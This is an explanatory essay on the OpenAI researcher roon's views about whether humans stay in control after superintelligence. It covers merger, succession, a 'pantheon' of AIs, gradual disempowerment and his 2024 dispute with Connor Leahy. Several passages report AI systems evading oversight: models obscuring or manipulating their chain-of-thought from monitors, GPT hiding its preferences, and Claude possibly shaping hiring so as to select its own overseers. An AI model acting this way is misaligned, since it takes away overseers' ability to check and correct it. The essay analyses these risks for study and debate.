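# roon on whether humans remain in control after superintelligence

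## Who is roon, and what would it mean for humans to stay in control?

roon is the pseudonym of a member of the technical staff at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. He posts on X (formerly Twitter) as @tszzl and publishes occasional essays at roonscape.ai. A good deal of his writing concerns two thresholds in the development of AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. If machines become superintelligent, humans might stay in charge of them, join with them or give way to them. roon has touched on all of these outcomes, and people who worry about AI risk, chiefly Connor Leahy and Zvi Mowshowitz, have answered him at length.

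These exchanges involve two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is who decides now whether and how to build AGI, which involves companies, engineers, investors and governments. The second is who will hold power once superintelligence exists. Answering one does not settle the other. Someone can believe that nobody is able to stop AGI and still expect humans to be in charge of the result, while someone else can believe that governments could stop it next year and that humans will lose control if they don't.

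### The public record

In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, recorded in October 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, what made roon special. Altman called him "a very lateral thinker" with a knack for phrasing observations, fun and "quite useful to talk to". Cowen then asked how that shaped the work Altman gave him. Altman answered that he rarely gets to have anybody work on anything, because researchers work on what they want to. That answer places roon among OpenAI's researchers at the time. Roon kept posting about AI in 2026, but posts don't show who employs their author, so his position at the end of 2026 is less certain. Altman described someone with interesting ideas who picks his own projects, which is a reason to read roon's posts as his own views and not as company policy.

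roon's essays are more deliberate than the rest of his output, but their tone still needs careful reading. "A Song of Shapes and Words", which *Song of Shapes, Words and Paths* quotes, deals with "wordcels", an internet insult for people who are better with words than with practical tasks. roon writes of people whose verbal skill "borders on self-sabotage" and pictures the online masses telling journalists to learn to code. He then suggests that such people are pure rent-seekers, who draw an income without producing anything, but adds in brackets that this is "wrong, but directionally interesting". Anyone who quoted the sentence without the brackets would make him seem to assert a claim he calls wrong. The essay "AGI Futures" and the 2026 posts about a "pantheon" of many powerful AI minds bear more directly on human control and should be read with the same care.

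Posts are even harder to interpret. In early 2026 roon wrote, "timeline to von neumann probes filling the heavens getting very short". A von Neumann probe is a hypothetical spacecraft that builds copies of itself from whatever it finds. The post could be a forecast, a joke about the mood of that month, or both. roon doesn't say who sends the probes or on whose behalf, so readers can't tell from the post who roon expects to end up in charge.

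In 2024, during a dispute with Leahy over whether anyone could still affect the arrival of AGI, roon explained why he deletes posts. He wrote that he does it "when miscommunication risk is high", and that deleted tweets hold no secret knowledge, since he wouldn't tweet secrets in the first place. He considers it antisocial to share screenshots of them.

By his own account, roon deletes the posts that readers are likely to misread, which skews what survives because those are also the posts that people screenshot and fight over. Many of his best-known lines therefore survive only in other people's quotations, sometimes with half the conversation missing. One critic in the 2024 dispute, Tolga Bilge, noted that one of roon's replies was already gone, then said he broadly agreed with the point it had made. Deleting a post doesn't amount to retracting it, since roon cited misreading as his reason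 and said nothing about changing his mind. Even so, a deleted post is decent evidence of what he once wrote but weaker evidence of what he believes. His essays, and the longer replies he gives when somebody presses him, deserve more weight.

### Control, merger and succession

Human control means that humans make the decisions that shape the future and can reverse what they have delegated to machines. As a small example, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its AI agents handled much of the troubleshooting for which teams used to hold office hours, while people still set the research priorities and "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). According to the same report, over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully still needed a person to step in at least once, and researchers handed off very little high-level planning.

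That description, which is the company's own, mixes two kinds of human involvement. People step into a long task because the agent gets stuck, and they will do so less as agents improve. They also decide whether to deploy a system, because that decision belongs to them. Only the second kind counts as control. People could in principle keep it however much the machines improve, and the argument is about whether they would in practice.

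Merger means that humans join with AI, physically or through close dependence, so that the two no longer compete as separate kinds. The most obvious form is a brain-computer interface, which lets a person's brain exchange signals with a computer. In *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), OpenAI announced that it was helping to fund a laboratory that develops these interfaces, with the long-term mission of "bridging biological and artificial intelligence". Merger can also happen gradually and without surgery. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* (early 2024) treats it as a spectrum that begins with ordinary earbuds. A chip in the author's pair already edits what he hears, sampling the surrounding noise dozens of times a second and controlling how much of a siren or a jackhammer gets through. Further along the spectrum, some employers spot tired workers on heavy machinery with headbands that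 read electrical activity in the brain. Further still, the author imagines a system with enough access to a person's brain data to state her wishes better than she can, and to write in seconds an essay she only had in mind. He expects people to need something like this to keep up with AI, but admits that nobody knows whether it would be enough.

Altman had made the case for merger years before, in a 2017 blog post called "The Merge". He thought it had already begun, and Dazed quotes him as writing, "Our phones control us." He argued for going further because he believed that two species that both want to be dominant will end up fighting unless they become "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else". The Debrief reports that he called a merge "probably our best-case scenario" and expected it to "get a lot weirder".

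In Altman's own example of a merger under way, the phone controls the person. He means merger as an answer to conflict between humans and machines, which leaves open whether the human or the machine makes the decisions. Someone who hopes for merger may be hoping to keep human control by other means, or may have given up on it.

Succession means that AI replaces humanity in control of the future, whether or not humans survive. Altman also described this outcome, as the alternative to a successful merge. Humans could serve as the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then dwindle into one more branch of the evolutionary tree. A bootloader is the small program that loads a computer's operating system at startup and then has nothing more to do. In this scenario nobody kills the humans, and they might live comfortably for a very long time, but their decisions would make little difference.

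People disagree about where merger ends and succession begins. Altman also wrote in 2017 that "we will be the first species ever to design our own descendants". In Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, a critic replies that Altman's good outcome would itself mean human extinction, since what comes out of the merge would no longer be human. The disagreement depends largely on what counts as a human. If a person who adds machine parts to her mind bit by bit is still that person at the end, she has changed but nobody has replaced her. If the "descendants" are new beings that start from human designs, the critic has a point, and calling them a merger just makes succession easier to accept. Altman's emphasis has since shifted. The Nation (2026) contrasts the 2017 post with his more recent statement that OpenAI wants tools that "augment and elevate people, not entities to replace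 them", and suggests that he wants to calm nerves about layoffs.

### Delegating and losing control

The definition of human control depends heavily on the word "reverse", and Altman's conversation with Cowen provides a good test of it. Altman said it would be to his shame if OpenAI were not the first big company with an AI chief executive. Cowen suggested that he must mean parts of the company, such as the finance department, but Altman said he meant the whole company. He could imagine staying on for the public side of the job while the AI made the decisions.

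Suppose OpenAI does this. If the directors can follow the accounts, recognise a bad decision, dismiss the AI and replace it with a person, they have delegated. Now suppose that ten years later no person at the company knows how to run it, the directors learn about the business only from the AI's summaries, and every competitor also has an AI chief executive, so returning to a human one would put the company out of business. The directors still have the same legal power to dismiss the AI, but they have lost control, or very nearly, even though the AI never seized anything. Writers on AI risk call it gradual disempowerment when this happens across the economy, the state and culture at once.

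Some people who debate these questions online doubt that human control makes sense once superintelligence exists. If there are many superintelligences, they argue, the economy and everything around it will change at machine speed, and humans will be far too slow to make the important decisions about economic policy or the legal system. If there is a single one with decisive power over the world (a "singleton"), it might enforce a few hard limits, above all a ban on building rivals, and leave people free to live as they like within them. That could be a good world to live in, but it would be strange to say that humans were running it.

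The answer to them accepts most of this but distinguishes delegation from disempowerment differently. Humans don't have to make each decision, but they do have to keep a real chance to grow, at their own pace, until they can take charge of meaningful resources again, perhaps by becoming superintelligent themselves. Handing the economy to machines, even for centuries, is delegation if humans keep that chance, but if they lose it they are permanently disempowered, however pleasant their lives are.

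This answer deals fairly well with the worry about speed, since slow owners employ faster and better-informed agents all the time. It deals less well with the singleton, because a ban on rivals would presumably also stop humans from becoming able to overrule the singleton. The exception would be a singleton designed to step aside on request, but people could learn whether that design had worked only by making the request. The answer also implicitly includes some merger, since humans who regained control by becoming superintelligent would have changed a great deal, and Altman's critic would ask whether they were still human.

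### "An Alien Mind"

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants a similar way back, but on a much shorter timescale. In *An Alien Mind*, published on September 6, 2026, he writes that internal results lead him to expect that progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems increasingly drive their own development. He thinks the hard part of automating AI research is doing it in a way that keeps people involved in the improvement process and "leaves the future in humanity's hands".

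Most of his proposals concern how companies build AI. He wants research to strengthen alignment (getting AI to try to do the right thing by human standards) and monitoring as AI advances, and he wants developers to coordinate on slowing down where confidence in those measures is lacking. He would like today's voluntary safety commitments to become widely mandated standards, which outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. He thinks no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Yet he also directs OpenAI's research towards self-improving AI, because he sees no other way to remain at the frontier.

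For the time after superintelligence, roon's stated aims are to preserve human agency, "enshrine an intrinsic value to being human", and make sure that humans remain in control of the future. He does not describe how people would govern minds that exceed their own, partly by choice, since he thinks most attention should go to the next few years.

His account of monitoring does show how humans can lose a way back to control without anyone deciding to give it up. OpenAI has mainly bet on reading the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The company tries not to train on that text directly, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything in it. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on this less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which the company often does have to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating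 their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any of it down. In terms of the AI chief executive, the directors still read the reports but learn less from them about what the chief executive is thinking.

Partly for that reason, Pachocki puts his long-term hopes in what he calls value alignment. A value-aligned AI would hold to human values whether or not it believed anyone was supervising it. If it worked, this would protect people when they could no longer check on the AI. But it would not by itself keep them in control, because a superintelligence could pass Pachocki's test for alignment even if nobody could overrule it, and the definition of human control requires that people can.

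He also worries about "a few people operating a large computer" doing what once took thousands of experts. Very few humans would be in control, and most of humanity might have no more say than if a machine were in charge.

Altman in 2017 saw merger as the best available outcome, while Pachocki in 2026 wants humans to keep hold of the future and doesn't mention merging. Because the company's chief executive and chief scientist have published such different hopes, roon's having worked there is little evidence of which outcome he wants.

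## Does roon want humans in charge, merged with machines or succeeded by them?

roon's plainest statement of preference closes a long post from early May 2026: "I want the human pantheon rather than machine god." He clearly opposes the machine god, a single mind that everybody looks up to. Who would be in charge in the future he prefers is harder to tell, partly because "human pantheon" is ambiguous. It could mean a world where people are the many powers and AI serves them, or one where the powers are AIs with varied and recognisably human characters. Humans keep control in the first. In the second they mostly get a choice of whom to follow.

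### The post about Claude

The post is about OpenAI's rival Anthropic and its AI model, Claude. *What Is Anthropic?*, a May 2026 article apparently by Mowshowitz, reproduces it with many of the replies. Hotes (2026) copied the same wording to an online discussion group on May 6, in *What is Anthropic?*. Two matching copies are useful because roon deletes so many posts.

roon describes Anthropic as an organisation that "loves and worships claude" and that Claude already runs "in significant part". He adds that other labs, OpenAI included, do some of the same. Then he guesses that Claude will help to screen job applicants for cultural fit and to assess how well employees are doing, which would let it "select and shape the people around it".

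If he is right, a company could lose control of its AI without the AI rebelling. Suppose Claude rates applicants a little higher when they share its outlook. The people Anthropic hires then train the next Claude, which rates the next applicants. A manager signs off on every hire and can overrule any rating. After ten rounds, managers could still do so, but few would want to, because Claude helped pick them too. roon says he isn't certain of any of this, and he gives no evidence that Claude already has such a role in hiring.

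He also cites Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how it wants Claude to think and behave. He quotes passages that allow Claude to refuse Anthropic's own requests as a "conscientious objector", and concludes that Anthropic treats Claude as its "highest authority". That seems too strong, because a right to refuse requests isn't a right to command. When Anthropic published the document in January 2026, in "Claude's new constitution", it also said that Claude should generally prioritize not undermining appropriate human oversight over its other aims. As written, the constitution therefore allows Claude to refuse tasks but not to stop people from correcting it.

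### What Anthropic's staff answered

Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, denied that any of this was evidence of worship. She attributed it to a concern about how traits generalise, because training a model to see itself as a mere tool may affect its behaviour in ways developers didn't intend. She also said it would probably be good for models and people to have "a much broader space of mind types", provided developers get there gradually. Her position is fairly close to wanting a pantheon. roon answered "100%" and admitted that he has a low bar for what counts as worship.

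A colleague of hers who posts as jeremy objected at more length. He wrote that he doesn't see Claude as a person, a tool or a deity, and that Claude isn't running the company. He grew up in a "culty environment" and says he almost never senses anything like it at work. He pointed out that monasteries don't employ a department to catch their god lying. He defended Claude's right to object as part of treating it as capable of moral reasoning, which in his view doesn't make it the final judge of what is good. He granted that human disempowerment and the strange new organisations made up of AIs and people are fair things to worry about.

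roon thanked him and conceded the "poetic/rhetorical flourishes", but he didn't withdraw the main charge: "I think you are setting up claude to be an ultimate arbiter of good". He added that this was "even a valid design choice".

jeremy has the better of the argument about worship. People who test a model for deception every day are not treating it as holy. But roon's worry doesn't depend on worship. An employee can regard Claude as a fallible new sort of thing and still ask it whom to hire, and if millions of people bring their moral questions to one model, it becomes an arbiter whatever its makers feel about it. That may be why two people from outside both companies took roon's side. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, called the post "fairly accurate" and found Anthropic's relationship to Claude "pretty scary". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, agreed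 with him. A commenter was less impressed and assumed that anything roon wrote about Anthropic would be biased or aimed at clicks. roon was indeed writing about a competitor, but that is more of a reason to doubt his description of the company than his point about relying on one model.

### Why a single good mind could still be a bad outcome

roon calls his post "cautionary" and says the danger is "the single point of failure". The theme was not new for him. "AGI Futures", his 2023 essay on how the arrival of AGI might turn out, had already treated a benevolent singleton as something that could go wrong.

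An allusion in the Claude post helps explain why someone might fear a mind that means well. roon writes that everyone craves the guidance of a moral superior, which he calls "the whispering earring". In Scott Alexander's short story of that name, an earring gives its wearer advice that is always better than what the wearer would have decided alone. At first it advises on large choices, and later on every movement. No single step harms the wearers, and they lead successful and well-loved lives, but when they die, the parts of their brains that do the thinking turn out to have withered away.

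If a benevolent singleton ran the world, people would be safe and probably happy, but after a few generations they could all lack the practice to take over if the singleton turned out to be wrong. It might well be wrong about something. If a well-meaning government in 1700 had been able to make its moral views permanent, some of those views would have been terrible. Later generations corrected them because people who disagreed had enough power to object.

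One reply is that a really good mind would know all this, so it would hold back, leave people room to make mistakes, and perhaps arrange its own replacement. Alexander's earring does start by telling each new wearer that it would be better to take it off, and the wearers who ignore that keep it for life. The reply covers a singleton that is good in every way that matters, but it doesn't help people find out whether theirs is. With several independent minds, they could at least ask one about another.

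### Tools, prostheses and merging

roon contrasts Claude with OpenAI's own GPT models, which he says have a soul "shaped like a tool". People appreciate GPT as they would a hand axe or a Porsche, and a friend told him she takes to it the questions that she would be embarrassed to ask Claude. Read alone, this looks like a case for humans in charge: build tools, and the people holding them decide.

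Aidan McLaughlin, who shares the tool view, defines a tool as something that "does not refuse man". It might push back, and it might refuse because of the law or company policy, but he finds the idea of Claude refusing on its own moral judgement "a bit terrifying". Antra, one of several people who answered him, argued that as AIs take on more complicated decisions, a "corporate policy" detailed enough to cover them all would amount to a set of values, and whoever wrote it would hold the power. The article's author asked what comfort there is in an AI that never refuses "when man could give it any instruction". An obedient superintelligence would put some humans in charge, and everyone else would depend on what those humans asked for.

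He also has an older objection, which bears more directly on whether the humans would stay in charge. He argues that the first thing people do with a tool AI is turn it into an agent, because agents are more useful. People could require the machine to always defer to them, but those who defer to the machine will often do better, so people will drop that requirement themselves. He gives OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, as an example of a product that is already more than a tool.

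One commenter's partial answer is that AI should behave like a good lower-court judge, who uses moral sense to interpret the law but doesn't make it. He values written rules because people can debate them, settle on them and then all follow them, including those who disagreed. He praises the Model Spec, OpenAI's rulebook for its models, because "we keep a changelog". This comes closer to the definition of human control than McLaughlin's obedience does, since people can see a rule and reverse it, although for now the "we" he refers to is a company, OpenAI.

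roon's phrase for what GPT is to its users, "a logical prosthesis for themselves", is as close as the Claude post comes to merger. A prosthesis belongs to the person who wears it. If somebody does most of her reasoning through GPT and thinks of the results as her own, she has joined with a machine in the loose sense that covers close dependence. roon presents this as the less worrying relationship, because GPT doesn't confront its user as another being with its own judgement. It isn't obvious that he should. The whispering earring is a kind of prosthesis as well, and a person may find it easier to disagree with an adviser than with something that feels like part of her own mind. Sasha Gusev, another participant, reported a small experiment in which GPT showed "clear and reproducible preferences" that it was simply better at obscuring. If that is right, GPT's users may be taking on some of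 its preferences without noticing.

In the same discussion, the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson argued outright for merging. He wrote that when a strong system meets a weaker one, either the strong one eats the weak one or "the two merge and become a new thing", and that keeping them apart has never worked. Altman's reasoning in "The Merge" is much the same. roon's preference for a pantheon suggests he sees at least one other possibility, in which several strong systems hold each other in check.

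### Succession and the strongest replicator

Roon's most direct statement on succession is older, from March 2024. In a reply to Leahy that Mowshowitz preserved in his newsletter, thezvi, roon denied being "e/acc" and said that he was "repelled by the idea of letting the strongest replicator win". Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that favours the fastest possible technological progress, and some of its supporters don't much mind if machines take over from humans. A replicator is anything that makes copies of itself, such as a gene, a virus or a computer program. Letting the strongest one win would mean accepting that whatever spreads best should control the future, even if it cared about nothing that people care about.

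This rules out a succession in which the strongest win, but not one that people choose, in which they build minds they admire and hand over control to them. The Claude post suggests that roon would have doubts about that as well, at least if the successor were a single "super-ethical being" that one company designed. Neither statement settles whether he would object to handing over to a varied group of admirable machines.

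His fondness for the philosopher Nick Land makes his position less clear. Land uses the word technocapital for technology and markets acting together as a force that no person directs. His 1994 essay "Meltdown" opens with the Earth "captured by a technocapital singularity" as "renaissance rationalization" and ocean navigation set off a runaway process of turning everything into commodities. In April 2026 roon began a post with "renaissance rationalization is a process that commodified itself rapidly". Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Roon* (2026) quotes the post in full. The phrase "renaissance rationalization" is unusual enough that he almost certainly took it from Land.

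roon draws a different conclusion from Land, who writes in the same essay that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future", in a tone closer to relish than alarm. roon argues that knowledge of how to build powerful technology has spread faster and faster since the Renaissance, and that AI speeds this up further because it can explain itself and help people build more of it. He concludes that the ability to train powerful models is becoming a commodity and that no small group of companies will get a runaway lead. He expects the public to capture "almost all of the benefits of superintelligence".

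So roon, like Land, describes a process that nobody steers, but he rejects Land's ending. Someone can believe in such a force without supporting it. Leahy believes in something similar, a mindless creature made of culture and incentives that feeds on the people of San Francisco, and he wants to hunt it. roon does welcome the process in his April post, but because of what he thinks it will do for people, which is hard to reconcile with wanting them replaced.

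His historical example is less reassuring than he makes it sound. European technology did reach everywhere "within a few centuries", but during that time Europeans used their lead to conquer a large part of the world. The outcome depends on whether a technology spreads faster than its first owners can turn it into lasting power. roon is probably right that AI spreads far faster than gunpowder did, but a superintelligence might also need far less time than an empire to make its lead permanent.

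People can also benefit from something without controlling it. Nearly everyone gains from cheap electricity, but hardly anyone has a say in how the grid works. Marginal Revolution adds that looser limits on the supply of energy and land would spread the benefits more widely. That suggests that if intelligence became cheap, power might collect with the people or machines that own whatever is still scarce.

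### Ten superintelligences

Suppose roon gets his pantheon, and it consists of ten superintelligences of about equal strength. Each is loyal to a group of people, such as a country, a religion or a company's shareholders, and none could defeat the other nine together.

This deals with the single point of failure as long as the ten machine gods really are different. If one goes wrong, the other nine can notice and resist it, and people who distrust what their own AI tells them can ask another. But if all ten learned from much the same text by much the same methods, they could share a blind spot and make the same mistake.

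Competition is the larger problem. Suppose the first group insists that a human council approve every major decision, which takes a week, while the second lets its AI decide at once. The second group gets the better deals, and its wealth grows by 30 per cent a year against the first group's 20. After twenty years it has about five times as much. Long before then, the first group will have noticed the gap and started to wonder whether to keep its council. If it gives the council up, its people no longer make the decisions that shape their future, even though nobody has conquered them and their AI has been loyal throughout.

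The strongest replicator here seems to be the practice of leaving humans out, which spreads from group to group. roon wants many powers and doesn't want the strongest replicator to win, but competition among many powers lets it win. In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that only a "singleton", his term for a single decision-making power at the highest level, could reliably stop evolution from selecting away the things people value.

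Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues made the broader case in "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), though neither they nor their later critics were writing about roon. The paper points out that states look after their citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. Companies serve people because people do the work and buy the products, and culture has to appeal to people because people pass it on. Once AI can do all of this, institutions can get by without humans and have less reason to respond to them, even if no AI wants power. When people lose influence in one area, they become more likely to lose it in others, because whoever gains economic power can use it to shape the law.

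A common reply is that loyal AI representatives would protect their owners. People usually fall into traps because they don't foresee them, and a superintelligent adviser would. In the example, the first group's AI would warn it about the race years ahead and propose a treaty under which all ten groups keep their councils and let the others inspect them. Superintelligences might be much better than governments at drafting such treaties and catching cheats. People would lose their jobs, but they would still have their property and a very capable AI to look after it.

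The reply works well for ten groups but gets weaker as the number grows, because a treaty among ten parties is far easier to police than one among ten thousand. In the April post, roon predicts that the ability to train powerful models will keep spreading. That spread would protect people from a machine god, but it would also make the treaty harder to keep. If the ten groups solved this by stopping anyone else from building a superintelligence, they would be close to acting as a singleton.

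OpenAI's leaders have proposed an early agreement of roughly this sort, though the company's position isn't evidence of roon's. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Greg Brockman would like the labs to agree on a limit to how intelligent their systems can be, and to raise it only when the necessary safeguards exist. A limit would also help the loyal representatives, since people can more easily check up on an adviser that is only somewhat cleverer than they are. But it would bind only the labs that agreed to it.

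A representative can bargain only with what its owner has. People who belong to none of the ten groups have no representative, and people without property have one with little to offer. In 2024 Altman suggested a remedy called "universal basic compute", in which everyone would get a share of a future model's computing power to use, resell or give away. That would give every person at least a small stake in the pantheon's politics. But if people can sell their share, some will sell it in a bad year and lose their representative as well.

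## Can anyone still steer the arrival of AGI, and what did roon's critics answer?

In late February 2024 roon posted that AI was accelerating and that "pretty much nothing needs to change course to achieve agi". He therefore called worrying about how soon AGI would come "idle anxiety", and said people would do better to ask whether their parents hated them or their wives loved them. He thought this should be especially clarifying coming from someone at OpenAI. He wrote that he, half his colleagues and Sam Altman "could drop dead and AGI would still happen", and that if he felt no control, nobody else should. In early March, Mowshowitz copied the posts and the long argument they started into thezvi.

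One of his readers complained that he had left the word "half" out of the quote, which changed its meaning. The misquoted version implies that AGI would arrive even if everyone at OpenAI died, because some other company would build it, while the original implies that if half of them died, the survivors would finish the job because they are already so close. roon may just have been exaggerating for effect, but the reader is right that these are different claims. roon's actual line is about how easily one company could replace its people, and it has little bearing on what would happen if a government closed the company or nobody could buy the chips.

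### People, chips and governments

A critic who posts as Simeon answered that fewer than 200 people at the forefront of AI were irreplaceable and that OpenAI alone was more than a year ahead. He wrote that any one of those people could affect the timelines and would have "blood on their hands" if the field went too fast and blew everyone up. His claim was partly compatible with roon's, since roon said AGI would still happen and Simeon said a few people could change when. If losing a star researcher delays the leading lab by three months, AGI still arrives, but three months later. However, roon had also told people that timelines were outside their control, which was false for about 200 of them if Simeon's estimate was roughly right.

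Simeon's case relied on OpenAI's lead, so it has weakened since. *roon (@tszzl)* (2026), an apparently machine-written summary of roon's posts, reports that by April 2026 he was describing a frontier with "several competing firms". With rivals that close, a resignation delays AGI much less than it delays the lab that the employee leaves.

PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI, said AGI requires "hordes of engineers with million dollar paychecks", an unrestricted supply chain for extremely complex hardware, and a public that allows companies to take the gamble. Hardware is the strongest of these points, because when an engineer quits, the remaining colleagues still know the method, but a lab that can't get chips has no such substitute.

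The United States has restricted chip exports to China since 2022, and Chris McGuire, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #165* (2026), expects the American advantage in computing power to last at least a decade. Peter Wildeford points out in the same newsletter that people smuggle chips past these controls. The controls are also meant to determine who is ahead, and a government that wanted to stop everyone would need to do far more. In *Import AI 421*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes a paper by researchers at MIRI on the technical tools this would take. MIRI is an institute whose leaders think superhuman AI would kill everybody.

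Tolga Bilge accepted much of what roon said but drew the opposite conclusion. He wrote that if even OpenAI had basically no control over the speed of development, it was "time for governments to step in". OpenAI could pause, but a less responsible company would take its place and receive the funding.

Suppose two labs both believe that a joint pause would be safest, but each knows that if it pauses alone, the other will build AGI first. Both carry on, and everybody at both labs can honestly say they have no control. A rule that bound both labs would give them some control, and neither would have to make a sacrifice the other could exploit. So "no single company can stop this" is a much weaker claim than "nobody can stop this", and roon's post moved from the first to the second without an argument.

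Another reader of Mowshowitz thought roon was basically right. If OpenAI gave up its lead or faced intrusive regulation, someone else would win, "quite likely someone worse", some months or a few years later. The reader granted that the delay might make the difference between a good future and a bad one, but wouldn't bet on it. This argument is a good reason not to regulate one company alone, and perhaps not one country alone, but it isn't a reason to reject an agreement that covers all the serious competitors.

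roon himself has supported something of the kind. In December 2024 he was a guest of Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, and The Cognitive Revolution's *roon's Heroic Duty* carries their conversation. He said there should be "some international coordination framework" around AI. He would also "obviously" sign the well-known statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Other insiders have gone further: Clark reports that about 1,337 employees asked the US to help them pace AI progress. That is Bilge's argument coming from people who, on roon's account in 2024, had no reason to feel any control.

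### Leahy's charge of surrender

When pause campaigners criticized him, roon replied that his post had been about worrying over things you can control. He added that it was fine to watch "the dance of the gods" but not to fret about the outcome, and that political culture wrongly treats "generalized anxiety" as a civic duty. Scott Alexander answered that God finds nothing funnier than letting ordinary mortals "gum up the carefully-crafted plans of false demiurges", and cited *The Lord of the Rings*. The joke has a serious point, since the hobbits who destroy the ring are ordinary people who, by roon's standard, shouldn't have bothered.

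roon's line about civic duty did find admirers. Under the copy of the exchange that Mowshowitz posted on LessWrong, one commenter explained such anxiety as a way of showing off. People who are visibly anxious about the latest political event imply that their reactions matter to the fate of the world. Calling this a duty stops them from noticing.

Leahy, who founded the AI company Conjecture, at first thanked roon for his candour, but later wrote that the gods have power only because they "trick people like this into doing their bidding". He argued that submission attracts clever and decent people because it takes away their fear. He illustrated this with a story that he asked readers to treat as fictional. Some researchers at a leading AI organisation had become depressed because they thought they were doomed if their company kept building AGI the way it was. Instead of quitting, protesting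 or petitioning the government, they drove into the desert and took a lot of acid. Afterwards they felt less stressed and no longer needed to confront their chief executive.

roon called this "super well written" and said that Leahy had mistaken him. Leahy was "obviously not powerless" and should do what he could for his cause, and his students weren't powerless either. But most people have no insight into whether AGI will cause ruin, just as they have none into whether a gamma-ray burst will end mankind, and it does them no good to spend their lives worrying about it. This was also the reply in which he rejected letting the strongest replicator win. He summed up his own spirituality as "find your duty and do it without fretting about the outcome". When a deployment had worried him, he had gone to OpenAI's leadership, and "in each case I was wrong to worry".

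In this reply, roon gives up the boldest part of the original posts. If Leahy has some power, we can't infer from roon's own sense of having no control that everyone else has none. A person who takes a concern to the leadership presumably thinks the leadership can decide something. Mowshowitz liked the reply for this reason. He distinguished the good message that people shouldn't waste time worrying about what they can't affect from the bad message that "no one can impact this". He also defended roon's visits to the leadership, arguing that most concerns should turn out fine if people raise them early enough.

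Leahy was less impressed. His second answer, which drew about 450,000 views, is long and full of shamans, demons and journeys through the underworld, but its complaints are fairly plain. He objected to treating peace of mind as a reason for doing something, because he wanted the world to be good whether or not he felt good about it. He paraphrased roon's spirituality as "I was just following orders". He also said that duty, as roon used the word, was "a morality that can justify anything", depending on which duty you pick.

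The complaint about duty is strong. Advice to do your duty calmly helps someone who has found the right duty, but it would help someone who designs nerve gas just as much, and roon had offered no way to tell the two apart.

Leahy's answer is weaker where he treats roon's optimism, and how easily managers could reassure him, as signs that the creature Leahy wants to hunt had captured roon. An engineer whose managers had properly addressed his concerns would show the same signs. An outsider couldn't tell which had happened without knowing what the concerns were and what the managers did about them, and roon didn't say.

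### What Leahy had not shown

roon's first response was "He kinda cooked my ass." He later told Shapira that he had been "partly being theatric" and that he thought both of them had made good points. Christian Keil, who was following the exchange, found a gap in Leahy's case. Leahy had explored why roon's worldview would be bad if it were wrong, but "he never says why you're wrong, just that you are". As Keil read it, roon held that the main forces shaping the world operate above the level of individual intention, and Leahy held that the world is a machine you can deliberately alter. He called Leahy's answer a near miss, and roon agreed with him.

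So did Leahy. He conceded that he had not shown roon to be "object level wrong", meaning wrong about AI itself. He had criticized the "defense mechanism" that he thought kept roon from reasoning well, and said he had argued the facts many times elsewhere. So a reader could follow the most widely seen part of the dispute without finding any argument that people can stop or delay AGI. Simeon, PauseAI and Bilge did make such arguments, but only in a few lines each.

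Mowshowitz thought both halves of Keil's summary were obviously true. People have to understand the large forces to influence them. Similarly, nobody decides that a river should flow downhill, but engineers who understand that it does can build a dam.

### Arjuna and Oppenheimer

On March 7 roon defended duty at greater length, also calling it dharma, a Sanskrit word for the right conduct required by a person's role. He sympathised with Leahy's wish for a good world, but argued that anxious people have less agency and so do less to bring one about. He reasoned that Leahy had presumably weighed founding Conjecture against other options, but didn't reconsider them every minute afterwards, just as a man who has chosen a partner doesn't reconsider each time another woman walks past. He wrote that "persistent action requires faith" because nobody can calculate all futures.

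He denied that this meant taking orders, though he saw honour in letting a trusted person define your duty if that person is braver and sees further. One of his examples was Arjuna, the warrior in the Bhagavad Gita, a Hindu scripture, who loses heart before a battle against his own kin until the god Krishna persuades him to fight. For roon, Arjuna must fight because it is right. The other example was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bomb. In roon's view, Oppenheimer had to build it despite the risks, and an indecisive Oppenheimer "would've ceded the bomb to the Germans".

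Mowshowitz found neither example convincing. As he understood the history, the Germans never got very close to a bomb, American leaders already saw Russia as the real enemy, and the Russians would have built one eventually anyway. He had never read the Gita, but in the passages he looked up, Krishna seemed to combine four separate arguments for killing one's friends: a god commands it, souls can't die, the other side started the war, and the war has to end. He thought so many different reasons looked "highly suspicious".

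The Oppenheimer example also contradicts roon's first post. If one physicist's hesitation could have handed the bomb to Germany, individuals matter a great deal. roon could consistently answer that somebody was always going to build the bomb and that Oppenheimer affected only who had it first. But then the people who build AGI may also be deciding who has it first, and they have good reason to be anxious about that.

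Mowshowitz mostly agreed with roon about commitment. He thought someone who takes on a great work can't argue about it every morning, but should reopen the question when circumstances change or important new information arrives. He disagreed about how often that will happen. He put choosing a life partner, a commitment you keep almost no matter what, at one extreme and building AGI, or trying to stop it, at the other. Pachocki's report in 2026 that OpenAI can rely less and less on reading its models' reasoning looks like the kind of news that should reopen the question.

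By December 2024 roon no longer endorsed everything he had written in the thread. He told Shapira that duty was a cure for paralysis. A researcher can't know in advance whether an ambitious project will work, and one who spends all his time worrying about it won't give the project his full skill. That is a sensible response to the fear that a project will fail, but concentrating harder doesn't address Leahy's worry about what happens if it succeeds.

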